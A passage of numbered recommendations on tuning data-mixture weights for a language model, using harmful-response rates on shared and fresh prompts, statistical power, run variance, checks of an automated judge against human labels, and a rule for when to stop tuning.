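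3. Before training any alternatives, write down the smallest gain that would be worth changing the mixture for, and work out how many prompts it takes to detect. With 200 shared prompts, a team can reliably detect a difference between 10 and about 17 per cent harmful responses, but little less. If smaller gains matter and more prompts aren't available, keep the default and use the prompts only to check for serious failures. *Tested* as statistics, but the choice of a worthwhile gain is a judgement.

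4. Train the default three times to see how much runs vary, then train two or three very different mixtures twice each, and test all of them on the same prompts. If runs vary by 1.5 points, this takes up to nine runs, and about 850 prompts give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 15 to 10 per cent between the default and any one alternative. *Inferred* from the formulas for noise and regret.

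5. Fit a separate weight for every source only if there is enough compute for about three runs per source. Include the mixture halfway between the fitted weights and the default as another candidate. *Partly tested:* the number of runs and the benefit of staying near a default come from pretraining experiments, while the halfway point is an inference.

6. Test the winner and the default on fresh prompts. Have people label a sample of responses from each, compare the judge's error rates, and count the prompts that it didn't score. *Tested* in evaluations of language models, though not in studies of mixture weights.

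7. Keep the default unless the winner's lead on the fresh prompts is at least the gain chosen in step 3 and clearly larger than its standard error. Stop tuning at that point either way, and start again only when the base model or the data change substantially. *Inferred:* no experiment has compared rules for when to stop.
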